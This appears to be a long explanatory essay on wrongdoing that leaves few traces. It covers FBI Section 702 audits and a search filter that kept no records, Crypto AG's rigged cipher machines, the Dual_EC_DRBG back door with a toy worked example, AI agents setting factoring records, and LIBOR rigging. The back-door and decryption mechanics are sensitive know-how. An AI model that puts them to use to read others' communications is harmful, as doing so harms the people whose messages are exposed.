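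The audits were weaker at catching mislabelled queries, because the Division audited every query labelled as concerning an American but only a selection of the others. In one set of checks, it looked at 10,667 queries that FBI staff had labelled as concerning foreigners and found 64 that concerned Americans. Staff had run most of these 64 without the required approval, but the queries were still in the logs, where an auditor could find them.

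The inspector general could not measure the effect of each reform separately, because the FBI had introduced so many within a few years. The change of default clearly removed most of the accidental searches. Batch jobs produced tens of thousands of improper queries between 2019 and 2021. After the FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for every batch job in September 2023, the auditors found only two batch queries that failed the legal standard. Written reasons probably helped too, by making staff think about the standard and giving auditors something to check. Most of these measures predated the 2024 act, so the act can't account for all of the improvement.

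The effect of discipline is harder to judge. By November 2024, the FBI had decided more than 800 cases and found negligence in six. It had referred one employee for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct. Some staff nevertheless talked of "FISA jail", and several witnesses worried that fear of punishment was discouraging legitimate searches. But none of the interviewees who ran queries said they were reluctant to do so themselves.

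The inspector general was more worried about whether the improvement would last. The FBI's own Office of Internal Auditing also checked every US person query, but its national security unit had more than a dozen vacancies and consisted of three employees and three contractors, whose contract was due to end in 2026. In March 2025 staff learned that the office would become part of another division, and its head resigned the next month. The inspector general wanted the National Security Division to keep auditing every query after the legal requirement to do so expired in April 2026.

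The FBI's records of its most sensitive search requests were also incomplete. Searches for politicians and journalists needed the deputy director's approval. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, said he had refused several, but the FBI kept no record of refusals and could not produce an example. The inspector general recommended recording refusals. The FBI objected that this would take additional resources without protecting anyone's privacy, and the inspector general replied that a spreadsheet would be enough.

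The review covered only one year, and the inspector general declined to conclude from it that the FBI's problems were "entirely in the past".

### A search tool that left no record

The review describes an advanced filter in the FBI's main search system. An agent looking at a foreign target's messages could use it to list the people who had been in contact with the target, choose one, and read that person's communications. If the person was American, this was in effect a US person query. But the system did not treat it as a query, so it did not require a lawyer's approval or a written reason, and it kept no record for the auditors to read.

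The National Security Division learned of the filter in about August 2024. Its lawyers cannot log in to the system, but they sometimes watch FBI staff use it during visits to field offices, and they have periodically identified functions that lead to violations. The Division promptly told the FISA Court about the filter. It then spent several months determining whether a filter search was legally a query, concluded that it was, and had the FBI switch the filter off in early 2025. The FBI later changed the system to record these searches and prompt users with the usual questions, then switched the filter back on.

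So FBI staff could keep using the tool for months after their overseers noticed it. Just Security points out that nobody has publicly established how long staff had been using it before the overseers noticed.

The Division thought most of the filter searches had probably met the legal standard, because each one narrowed an earlier query. This is plausible but not certain, since an agent may have good grounds to search for a foreign suspect but none to single out a particular American in the suspect's inbox. The Division also acknowledged that filter searches for Americans had probably broken the rules on approval, written reasons and record-keeping. It found no sign that anyone had used the filter to look up politicians or journalists, but such searches would be hard to detect without records.

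### What auditors can learn from records

A hypothetical example shows how far the missing searches could change the compliance rate. Suppose FBI staff ran 10,000 US person queries in a year, and the system failed to record 30 per cent of them. (The 30 per cent is invented, and nobody knows the true share.) Auditors check all 7,000 recorded queries, find 98 violations and correctly report a compliance rate of 98.6 per cent. The overall rate could be anywhere from 69.02 per cent, if none of the 3,000 unrecorded queries followed the rules (3,098 violations in total), to 99.02 per cent, if all of them did.

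More generally, let c be the compliance rate among recorded queries, u the share of queries that went unrecorded, and x the unknown compliance rate among those. Then

overall compliance = (1 − u) × c + u × x.

Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, the overall rate can vary by as much as u. Checking the recorded queries more carefully improves the estimate of c but does not narrow that range.

The true figure depends on which rules one counts. The 98.6 per cent rate covers all the rules, including those on approval and written reasons. The system never prompted users for either when they used the filter, so x would be close to zero for filter searches about Americans, and the overall rate would be near the bottom of the range. If one counts only the legal standard for a justified search, and the Division's guess is right, the overall rate would be near the top.

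Auditors often check a random sample instead of every record. If a fraction v of the records contain violations, the chance that a sample of n records catches at least one has the same form as Stigler's formula for the repeat offender:

1 − (1 − v)ⁿ.

This assumes a large pool of records and an auditor who recognises any violation they see. If v is 1.4 per cent, about the rate in the inspector general's review, a sample of 100 has a 76 per cent chance of including a violation and a sample of 300 has a 99 per cent chance. Rare abuses are harder to catch. The Division once checked a random sample of 498 queries from across the FBI. If one query in a thousand had been a deliberate abuse, that sample would have had only a 39 per cent chance of including one.

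A larger sample solves that problem but does not help with missing records. In the formula, v is the violation rate among existing records, so unrecorded searches do not affect it, no matter how many there were or how many were improper. Even an audit of every record, which the 2024 act required, cannot catch a violation that left no record. To find one, an auditor has to examine the system itself, for instance by running a test search and checking whether it appears in the log.

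### A secret ruling and a lapsed law

The FISA Court reviews the government's Section 702 procedures every year. In March 2026 it approved another year of collection, according to lawmakers and congressional aides cited in the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The order is classified, and the Senate Intelligence Committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat asked the government to finish reviewing it for release and publish it within 15 days. Senator Ron Wyden read their letter into the public record on 30 April, but the government had not published the order by early December.

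The 2024 act was supposed to prevent such long delays. It gave the government 180 days to complete a declassification review of any FISA Court opinion containing a significant interpretation of the law, according to ODNI (2026), the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. The deadline for a ruling from mid-March fell in September. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, calls the ruling a rebuke and accuses the Trump administration of misusing Section 702 and then breaking the law to hide the misconduct. Outsiders cannot judge how serious the court's criticisms are until they can read them.

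The public had not seen the ruling when Congress had to decide whether to renew Section 702. After a short extension in the spring, the law was due to expire on 12 June 2026. Democrats turned against another extension when President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). On 11 June the House failed to pass the extension, and the law lapsed for the first time since 2008.

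The collection continued because, under the law's transition rules, court approvals already in force last until they expire, and companies must keep complying with orders issued under them. The FISA Court also keeps its power to supervise the surveillance. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for tighter limits on the searches, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target. Two Republican committee chairmen have asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill any gap in surveillance.

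In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Attorney General asked Congress to restore Section 702. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the newly elected Congress took office. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted to renew it before then, because he expected the new Congress to insist on a very different law. More than 25 civil society groups opposed using the defence bill and asked for a warrant requirement. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether the bill would include the renewal.

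### Whether a judge should approve each search

Critics mainly argue that the Fourth Amendment normally requires a neutral judge to approve a search of an American's private messages, and that approval by an FBI lawyer is no substitute. Courts have partly accepted this. In 2019 the Second Circuit held that a US person query is a separate Fourth Amendment event from the original collection of the messages. The trial court in that case later ruled that the FBI's queries were unconstitutional because the FBI had no warrant and no recognised exception applied.

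Just Security also uses the government's own figures to answer officials' past objection that requiring warrants would overwhelm the courts. That objection was more plausible when the FBI ran more than 200,000 queries a year; 7,413 were reported for 2025. Most warrant proposals would also let the FBI first check whether the American had been in contact with a target, and apply for a warrant only if so. By the government's statistics, that would cut applications by 62 to 98 per cent, leaving about 150 to 2,800 a year at the 2025 level. The true number could be higher, since the critics themselves stress that some searches are missing from the total.

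Supporters of the current system reply that it has improved and that the intelligence is too valuable to put at risk. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702, according to Michigan Public (2026). The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had found little value in the phone records programme, wanted to preserve this one. Its 2023 report recommended changes to protect privacy while keeping the programme's security value, and Congress adopted several the next year. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of private citizens, said the Section 702 powers were crucial to national security and did not threaten civil liberties if the right culture and oversight were in place. The FISA Court observed in April 2024 that the fall in queries meant less intrusion on Americans'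 privacy.

The evidence of improvement is strong for the searches that auditors could see. The evidence of value mostly concerns the collection as a whole, but a warrant rule for US person queries would still let the government collect and read foreigners' messages as before. The dispute depends on how much the FBI gains by searching for Americans without a judge's permission. The inspector general reported that witnesses feared the FBI might miss threats as queries declined, but neither the FBI nor the inspector general had analysed why the number was falling.

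A judge would give stronger protection than an FBI lawyer against a search that somebody openly requests, but a warrant requirement would have failed for searches made through the filter, just as the existing approval requirement did. The law already required approval for every US person query when FBI staff were using the filter. They could avoid that requirement without knowingly breaking any rule, because the software never indicated that they were running a query.

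## Secretly weakened encryption, and code-breaking with AI

Passive decryption is probably the hardest hidden harm to detect. An eavesdropper copies an encrypted message in transit and breaks the encryption on a private computer. The original arrives on time and unaltered, so inspecting it would not reveal that somebody else had read it. An unlogged FBI search, by contrast, still runs on the FBI's own system, where an auditor can look for gaps.

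An eavesdropper may expose the spying by acting on a message, or a colleague may reveal it. Otherwise, outsiders can only check whether the encryption is weaker than it should be. They had little success with Crypto AG, a cipher-machine maker that intelligence agencies secretly owned, and only partial success with Dual_EC_DRBG, a public standard in which the NSA is widely believed to have planted a weakness.

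### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a firm in Zug, Switzerland, sold cipher machines to about 120 countries in the decades after the Second World War. Its customers included Iran, India, Pakistan and several South American governments, according to TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm*. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company. The BND sold its share in 1993 to the CIA, which owned the company until 2018.

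The machines encrypted a message by combining it, letter by letter, with a long stream of random-looking characters. The recipient's machine, set to the same key, produced the same stream and removed it. An eavesdropper who could predict the stream could remove it too. Some favoured governments got secure machines. The NSA helped design the machines sold to the rest, so that the stream looked random but repeated soon enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. A buyer who tested one of these would have seen random-looking text come out and the correct message reappear at the other end.

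A few people came close to the truth. In the late 1970s Mengia Caflisch, one of the firm's engineers, found weaknesses in its designs, but her superiors blocked stronger designs. In 1986 President Reagan publicly cited intercepted Libyan messages after a bombing in Berlin, which made some customers suspicious. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a salesman who knew nothing of the scheme, and held him for nine months. The firm paid for his release and then sacked him, and he took his suspicions to the press. Several countries suspended their contracts, though Iran soon resumed buying. The Swiss police investigated and found no proof.

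The *Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF told the full story in February 2020, fifty years after the purchase, using internal CIA and BND histories. The Swiss parliament's audit committee for the intelligence services (GPDel) then spent nine months establishing what Swiss officials had known. Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair* reports that the country's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 that the CIA was behind the firm, and that it later worked with the Americans to gather information from foreign sources. The service did not inform the responsible minister. Overseers first heard of the matter in 2019, about a year after the operation ended, according to Vumetric's *Swiss spies knew about Crypto AG compromise* (2020).

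Even then, the service did not explain itself well. GPDel (2020) found that the service's director had ordered a review in the summer of 2019, although his predecessor had never told him about the affair and the service had not yet heard of the journalists' research. But the service then played down the case's relevance to its current work instead of investigating its own past.

Switzerland's neutrality may have given officials a reason not to tell ministers about the operation. The lawyer Oliver Diggelmann told Swissinfo that the affair clearly violated neutrality law, while the political scientist Laurent Goetschel said the question arose only if the authorities knew. If Goetschel is right, a government is safer if it isn't told. The service also benefited from the weakened machines, so the Swiss officials best placed to expose the operation had good reasons to keep it secret.

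### A public standard with a possible back door

Unlike Crypto AG's designs, which customers could not examine, the specification of Dual_EC_DRBG was public. It describes a random number generator, the part of an encryption program that produces secret keys. Most generators start from a secret number, called the state, and calculate a series of outputs from it, updating the state each time. Some outputs become keys. Others are sent unencrypted, because security protocols also need random numbers that both sides can see. Nobody should be able to work out the secret outputs from the public ones.

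Dual_EC_DRBG uses two published constants, P and Q. A toy version with small numbers shows how these constants could hide a back door. In this version, Q is 5, P is 10, and each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 23. If the state is 7, the generator outputs the remainder of 5⁷, which is 17, and replaces its state with the remainder of 10⁷, which is 14. If the numbers were hundreds of digits long, nobody could work back from the output to the state.

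But suppose the person who picked the constants got P by cubing Q (5³ is 125, which leaves a remainder of 10). That person can find the new state by cubing the output. The output is 17, and 17³ is 4,913, which leaves a remainder of 14. This works because (5⁷)³ equals (5³)⁷. From the new state they can calculate every later output, starting with the remainder of 5¹⁴, which is 13.

The real generator replaces these numbers with points on an elliptic curve, a set of pairs of numbers with a rule for adding one pair to another. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but reversing the multiplication is impractical. NIST, the US standards agency, published the generator in June 2006 without explaining where Q came from. Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, a short conference talk in August 2007, pointed out that some number e must exist for which P = eQ. An output comes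 from a point rQ, where r is secret. Anyone who knows e can calculate

e(rQ) = r(eQ) = rP,

and rP gives the next state.

The generator omits 16 bits from each output, so the attacker must try up to 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities and use the following output to discard the wrong ones. In all, 32 bytes of output are enough, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*. An eavesdropper could collect that much from a single secure web connection.

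### Why the standard survived

Shumow and Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, had shown that someone could hold e. Only whoever chose the constants could confirm whether anyone did. Some specialists had noticed the problem earlier but had not drawn public attention to it, and NIST had already published the standard despite other researchers' warnings about flaws in its output.

Experts also misjudged how much the back door mattered. In *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, the security writer Bruce Schneier advised against using the generator, but he could not see the point of such an obvious back door in a generator too slow for anyone to want. RSA Security had already made it the default in its BSAFE software in 2004, according to Niederhagen's slides, *Dual EC*. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the company $10 million under a contract that made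 the generator the default. RSA Security denied knowingly adopting a flawed generator.

Approval by several standards bodies was less reassuring than it looked. The history *Dual EC* (2015) describes how the NSA controlled both NIST and ANSI, a private American standards organisation, and how ANSI in turn controlled the international body, ISO.

A leak finally changed the outcome. In September 2013, newspapers used documents from Edward Snowden to describe an NSA effort to weaken commercial encryption, and NIST advised people to stop using the generator. In April 2014, nearly seven years after the talk, NIST announced the generator's removal from its guidance.

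By then, someone had already exploited the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG. Juniper Networks used the generator, with its own Q, in its NetScreen firewalls, which also ran virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted links between a company's offices. At some point in 2012 an intruder altered the code, as the blog Cryptography Engineering (2015) describes, and made the encryption breakable by replacing only a few constants. Anyone who knew the matching e could then read VPN traffic without tampering with the devices again. Juniper had meant to pass the output through a second generator, which would have blocked the attack, but a programming error let the raw output through.

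Juniper found the change when it reviewed its own code and announced it in December 2015, more than three years after it was made. Researchers compared the software before and after the repair and worked out how the attack worked. This work did not reveal whose messages the intruder had read, because inspecting the code can expose the weakness but not what was read on someone else's computer.

### Factoring records with AI agents

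Code-breaking has long needed rare skills, and AI is making them easier to obtain. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on a public number N that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor N can decrypt the messages. Cryptographers measure progress by factoring published challenge numbers, and from 2020 the record was 829 bits, or 250 decimal digits.

The factoring record was broken twice in September 2026. On 3 September, Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with Devin, the company's coding agent. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of the AI company Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with its model Claude, according to Weis (2026) in *RSA-896*. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips, or GPUs, and used idle machines, according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.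 They did not find a new factoring method. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that the second effort took about 30 GPU-years, on up to 2,048 chips over ten days.

With the best known method for ordinary computers, the work grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

By this formula, breaking a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as breaking an 896-bit one. That is around 900 GPU-years, or just over five months on 2,048 chips. A 2,048-bit key, the usual size today, would take about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit one. In November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to further reduce the work needed to attack 1,024-bit keys, though larger keys remained safe, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*.

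Weis and Lu published their results, but an organisation with a few thousand spare GPUs could secretly attack an old 1,024-bit key in the same way, and the key's owner would see nothing unusual.

### Two discoveries, two kinds of disclosure

Anthropic also found weaknesses in the mathematics behind newer ciphers. According to Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The New Crypto Wars*, it reported better attacks in July 2026 on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a simplified form of AES, the standard cipher for bulk data. Neither attack affected systems in use.

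In November it had results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind much of the encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers (post-quantum cryptography). Anthropic shared them on the 16th with outside cryptographers from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 experts who had organised to assess such claims, and published them on the 30th. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack was no practical threat to NIST's standards, because it needs a large quantum computer and far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. The panel expected the attack to improve.

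The two weeks of partial secrecy had a downside. Rumours spread that a laboratory had broken 2,048-bit RSA, and Germany's cybersecurity agency began examining the claim, according to *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026). Still, independent experts could check the actual result and publish their reasoning.

The public learned much less about a second discovery. On 2 December the NSA (2026) urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum encryption faster, because AI companies had reported weaknesses in cryptography now in use. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses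 posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They withheld their methods, the dates of discovery and the names of the affected algorithms.

Outsiders soon guessed where the weakness was. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who inferred that it probably affected 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect a large share of web traffic and messaging. Google then announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting certificate authorities' keys based on one of these curves from 15 March 2027, according to *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). A capable attacker could follow the same clues, so the secrecy mostly hid the method.

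Outsiders can't tell how long the weakness has been known. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA had known about it for at least eleven years, partly because the agency's 2015 list of ciphers for top-secret information left out 256-bit curves. This is speculation, and an agency might prefer larger curves out of caution. But if Wang is right, the NSA could have read selected recorded traffic for years without the senders finding out.

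### The case for secrecy, and the reply

The US government has a formal procedure for handling software flaws, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. When an agency finds a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, officials from intelligence, law enforcement and civilian departments weigh the benefit of getting it repaired against the benefit of keeping it for spying. The rules, which the White House published in 2017, favour disclosure in most cases. But the deliberations are secret, the NSA runs the secretariat, and agreements with foreign partners or contractors can keep a flaw out of the process.

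The procedure suits flaws that a company can fix with an update. When the weakness is in the mathematics of a cipher, there is no single maker to notify, and thousands of organisations have to replace the cipher themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement mentioned close consultation with officials but no such formal weighing of interests.

Two people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography and give the agency the first look at significant findings (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Reuters via Geo News, 2026). They also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the NSA's request. It is unclear whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

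Intelligence agencies have a serious argument for secrecy. A target that learns its cipher is broken will change it, and the agency will lose the source. Crypto AG is said to have helped the United States follow Egypt's side of the Camp David peace talks in 1978 and Britain follow Argentina's forces in the Falklands War, and neither would have been possible if the customers had known the encryption was weakened. Publishing a way to break a cipher also lets criminals and foreign spies use it while everyone else is still replacing the cipher. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such research and when.

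Outsiders can exploit flaws that agencies keep secret, though agencies sometimes defend the practice by arguing that "nobody but us" could use them. Dual_EC_DRBG seemed to fit this argument especially well, because using its back door required a number that only its designer could know. At Juniper, an intruder got around that by replacing a constant with their own. Software flaws are even harder to keep exclusive. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years, until unknown hackers stole the agency's tool for exploiting it. Other attackers then used the tool in the WannaCry outbreak of May 2017, which disrupted British hospitals even though Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier.

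Mathematical discoveries are especially hard to monopolise, because a rival can make them without stealing anything. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian argued that foreign AI companies would do the work that Americans could not. Some estimates cited to Reuters put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Soghoian also objected that outsiders never know whether the NSA's spies or its defenders are in charge, according to Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, warns that restricting the search for flaws could leave American consumers, companies and the government more exposed.

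The agencies have a much stronger case for delaying disclosure by months than for keeping a flaw secret indefinitely. A delay gives defenders time to replace the cipher, provided that somebody tells them to start. If the flaw stays secret, they keep using the cipher, and the agency that benefits from the secrecy also judges whether an adversary has found the same flaw. Letting the NSA see a flaw first would therefore require a fixed date for telling the public, and someone other than the NSA to enforce it.

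### Oversight without traces of use

The chance of catching an individual act of decryption, p in Becker's terms, is nearly zero, and no penalty makes up for that. Oversight can still cover the design of the cipher, the officials and researchers who know about a weakness, and how long a doubtful cipher stays in use.

Open review of designs works better than the seven-year delay over Dual_EC_DRBG suggests. Researchers explained the possible back door only fourteen months after NIST published the standard, but they couldn't make NIST withdraw it. NIST in effect waited for proof that only the NSA could provide. A standards body could instead put the burden of proof on the designer by rejecting any constant whose origin the designer can't demonstrate.

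AI may help settle old doubts about whether encryption was secretly weakened. NIST's elliptic curves, adopted in 2000, came from unexplained starting numbers that the NSA supplied. In October 2026, Anthropic showed that an ordinary random number generator, started from timestamps, would produce those numbers. This makes it less likely that the curves were deliberately weakened, though questions about their origin remain. Restrictions on AI cryptography research would also make such checks harder.

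Reviewers have to check the finished product as well as the published standard. They could not have found Juniper's altered constants by reading the Dual_EC_DRBG specification. Buyers of a closed system, such as Crypto AG's customers, gain little from review unless they insist on seeing the design.

A duty to disclose covers people who already know about a weakness. In Switzerland, a firm rule that the intelligence service must inform its minister might have shortened the 26 years of silence. The service could have ignored the rule, but a parliamentary committee could question the Swiss officials who knew, whereas decryption on a foreign computer was out of its reach. For AI companies, the lattice results show that a laboratory can consult independent experts before publication without a delay of years. CIRG also wants laboratories to report which systems they attacked without success and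 how hard they tried. Otherwise outsiders can't tell a cipher that survived months of attack by a strong model from one that nobody tested.

Replacing old ciphers is the only one of these measures that does not depend on discovering who is reading what. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. CIRG recommends hybrid encryption, which combines two ciphers based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. A hybrid also protects against a back door in one of its ciphers, even if nobody finds it. CIRG also recommends building systems so that engineers can replace a cipher quickly.

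The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple test of whether a replacement will come in time. Let x be the number of years a message must stay secret, y the years until the replacement is complete, and z the years until an attacker can break the old cipher. Some messages will be exposed if

x + y > z.

Suppose medical records must stay private for 20 years, replacing their cipher takes two years, and the current cipher will hold for ten. The first two figures add up to 22, well above ten. Even if the replacement were instant, the records would still need 20 years of privacy, so those sent today under the old cipher would become readable halfway through that period. A new cipher cannot protect copies that adversaries already have, and the NSA warned in its December notice that they are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

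## Quiet market manipulation, from LIBOR to trading algorithms

Price rigging can persist even though anyone can look up a price, which should make it easier to discover than a broken cipher. From the 1980s until 2023, the London Inter-bank Offered Rate (LIBOR) helped set the interest on loans and financial contracts around the world. Traders at several banks nudged it for years, although people in the markets could see the rate and each bank's submission every working day. Statisticians noticed that something was wrong with the rate, but only the traders' emails proved who had tried to move it and why.

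### How one bank could move the rate

LIBOR was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from each other. *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (Leggatt, 2025), the UK Supreme Court's judgment on two traders' appeals, cites a 2012 estimate that contracts worth well over $300 trillion used it. A company might pay LIBOR plus 2 per cent on a loan. Many other contracts were interest rate swaps, in which one side pays a fixed rate on a notional sum and the other pays whatever LIBOR turns out to be.

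Shortly after 11 each morning, each of the 16 banks on the US dollar panel submitted the rate at which it could borrow. An agent of the British Bankers' Association, the trade body that ran LIBOR, discarded the four highest and four lowest rates and published the average of the rest. The banks did not have to show that they had borrowed at the rates they submitted. On some days there were no suitable loans to go by, and the employee responsible, known as the submitter, had to choose from a range of plausible figures.

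In November 2005 Matthew Connolly, who supervised derivatives traders at Deutsche Bank in New York, emailed the bank's dollar submitter in London. Connolly's traders were due to receive payments based on one-month LIBOR on about $15 billion, and he wanted the rate higher. The submitter had been thinking of 4.29 per cent but put in 4.295. That figure landed among the middle eight, and the other seven were all 4.29, so the average became

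(7 × 4.29 + 4.295) / 8 = 4.290625,

or 4.29063 after rounding. On $15 billion over one month, the difference was worth about $7,800 to Deutsche Bank. Someone with a $200,000 loan tied to the same rate would have paid an extra ten cents that month. For every trillion dollars of contracts that used that day's rate, about $520,000 moved from one side to the other. Half the people affected gained, and hardly any of them could have known which half they were in.

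Discarding the extreme figures limited how far a bank acting alone could move the published rate, but did not stop it from doing so. Suppose 16 banks would honestly submit 4.20, 4.21 and so on up to 4.35 percent. The middle eight run from 4.24 to 4.31 and average 4.275. If the bank at 4.24 submits 4.40 instead, the agent discards its figure, but the bank at 4.32 moves into the middle group. The middle eight now run from 4.25 to 4.32 and average 4.285, so the published rate rises by one basis point, or hundredth of a percentage point. Submitting a figure even higher than 4.40 would not raise the rate any further.

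Traders got round that limit by recruiting others. Submitters often asked brokers where the market stood, and a friendly broker could suggest a convenient figure to several banks at once. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, describes in its *Final Notice* (2013) to the Royal Bank of Scotland how one of the bank's traders made at least 23 "wash trades" between September 2008 and August 2009. Such trades cancel each other out and serve only to generate commission. In the same period the bank made at least £199,000 in corrupt payments to two broker firms.

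### What the statistics could show

Banks distorted LIBOR for two reasons. During the financial crisis, some submitted rates that were too low, which became known as lowballing, because a high rate would have suggested that other banks considered them risky. Traders like Connolly distorted it for profit, and wanted the rate up on some days and down on others. Leggatt notes that this was harder to detect because the profitable direction depended on what the trader held that day, which outsiders couldn't see.

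Lowballing pushed the rate down for months, so it showed up in comparisons with other prices. In May 2008 the *Wall Street Journal* compared banks' submissions with the cost of insuring their debts against default. For several banks the insurance had become much more expensive, but their reported borrowing costs had not risen to match. Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues then tested the dollar rate in *LIBOR Manipulation?* (2012), first circulated in 2008. They found some odd individual submissions but concluded that the evidence did not fit effective manipulation of the one-month rate.

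In *Does the LIBOR Reflect Banks' Borrowing Costs?* (2010), Snider and Youle reasoned that a bank wanting a lower rate has little reason to go far below the fourth-lowest submission, since the agent will discard anything beyond it. If trading profits were driving submissions, many figures should bunch near that cutoff, and they did. The bunching was good evidence of a motive, but it couldn't show which traders were involved or when. In the examples that regulators later published, a trader's request usually moved a bank's submission by two basis points or less, and honest submitters could easily disagree by that much.

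### What the regulators knew

The Financial Services Authority received many warnings about lowballing. Its *Internal Audit report* (2013) covers January 2007 to May 2009. The auditors searched 17 million documents and emails and read the roughly 97,000 that mentioned LIBOR or its euro equivalent, EURIBOR. They found 74 sets of communications that referred to lowballing or could be read that way, and judged 26 to be direct references. The clearest were two telephone calls from Barclays in March and April 2008. None of the 97,000 documents mentioned requests from traders.

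The FSA had another explanation for the strange rates. Banks had almost stopped making longer-term loans to each other, so submitters had few real loans on which to base their rates, and LIBOR would have drifted away from other rates even if everyone had been honest. The Bank for International Settlements and the International Monetary Fund both published analyses in 2008 that recognised the drift without concluding that banks were lowballing. Submitting rates for LIBOR was also not a regulated activity, and the FSA was busy trying to keep banks from collapsing. In October 2007 the team supervising Barclays had four staff and half of a manager's time.

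The auditors still concluded that the Financial Services Authority (FSA) should have considered lowballing, particularly from April 2008. FSA executives accepted the findings, but the *FSA Internal Audit review of LIBOR Management Response* (2013) also raises the question of how much oversight by supervisors is feasible. That is a reasonable defence for missing the traders' requests, of which the FSA had no hint, but a weak one for failing to consider lowballing, because a bank had telephoned the FSA about it.

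### The emails

By May 2009 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an American regulator, had demanded information from several firms about their submissions, and Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) was working with it. The banks' archives contained evidence that could not be found in the public figures. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012) to Barclays lists at least 173 requests for dollar LIBOR submissions between January 2005 and May 2009, along with 58 for EURIBOR and 26 for yen LIBOR. At least 14 traders made these requests, some on behalf of friends at other banks.

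In March 2006, a trader with about $80 billion of contracts depending on the following Monday's rate asked for a very low submission, preferably so low that the agent would discard it. That Monday, the submitter told a second trader, who had also asked for a low figure, that he would submit 4.90 although he "should be posting" 4.91. The second trader promised to write the submitter's name in golden letters in a book about the business, and the submitter replied that he would prefer not to be in any book.

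The FSA had the requests, so it could test whether they had worked. It compared 111 requests for dollar submissions with what Barclays submitted that day and the day before. About 70 per cent of the submissions matched the request, 14 per cent did not, and the rest were unclear. On 15 February 2006, for example, a trader wanted the three-month rate unchanged or lower. Three banks had submitted lower rates than Barclays the day before, but none did that day, and the next day Barclays was back in line with the published rate. To anyone who saw only the figures, Barclays would have appeared to change its estimate for one day.

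Many people inside Barclays knew about the requests. Traders discussed them openly at their desks, and at least one would shout across the room to check that no colleague wanted the opposite. In March 2006 a trader told a manager by email that the desk influenced the submissions, and the manager did nothing. The bank had no specific controls on submissions until December 2009. Staff raised other concerns about LIBOR with its compliance department three times in 2007 and 2008, without effect. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) also reported receiving a false attestation that controls on submissions were adequate. No trader or submitter seems to have told the FSA about the requests during the years its auditors examined. The United States has since begun paying rewards for reports of financial misconduct.

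The FSA fined Barclays £59.5 million in June 2012, seven and a half years after the earliest trader's request it had found. Investigators relied much more on the bank's cooperation, which the FSA called extremely good, and on the traders' habit of putting requests in writing than on any statistical test.

### Eight convictions quashed

The emails showed what the traders had asked for, but courts have struggled to decide whether it was a crime. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) prosecuted 20 people in Britain. Juries convicted seven, two pleaded guilty and 11 were acquitted. Tom Hayes, who had traded yen derivatives at UBS and Citigroup, was sentenced to 14 years in prison, reduced to 11 on appeal. Carlo Palombo of Barclays was sentenced to four years for trying to influence EURIBOR.

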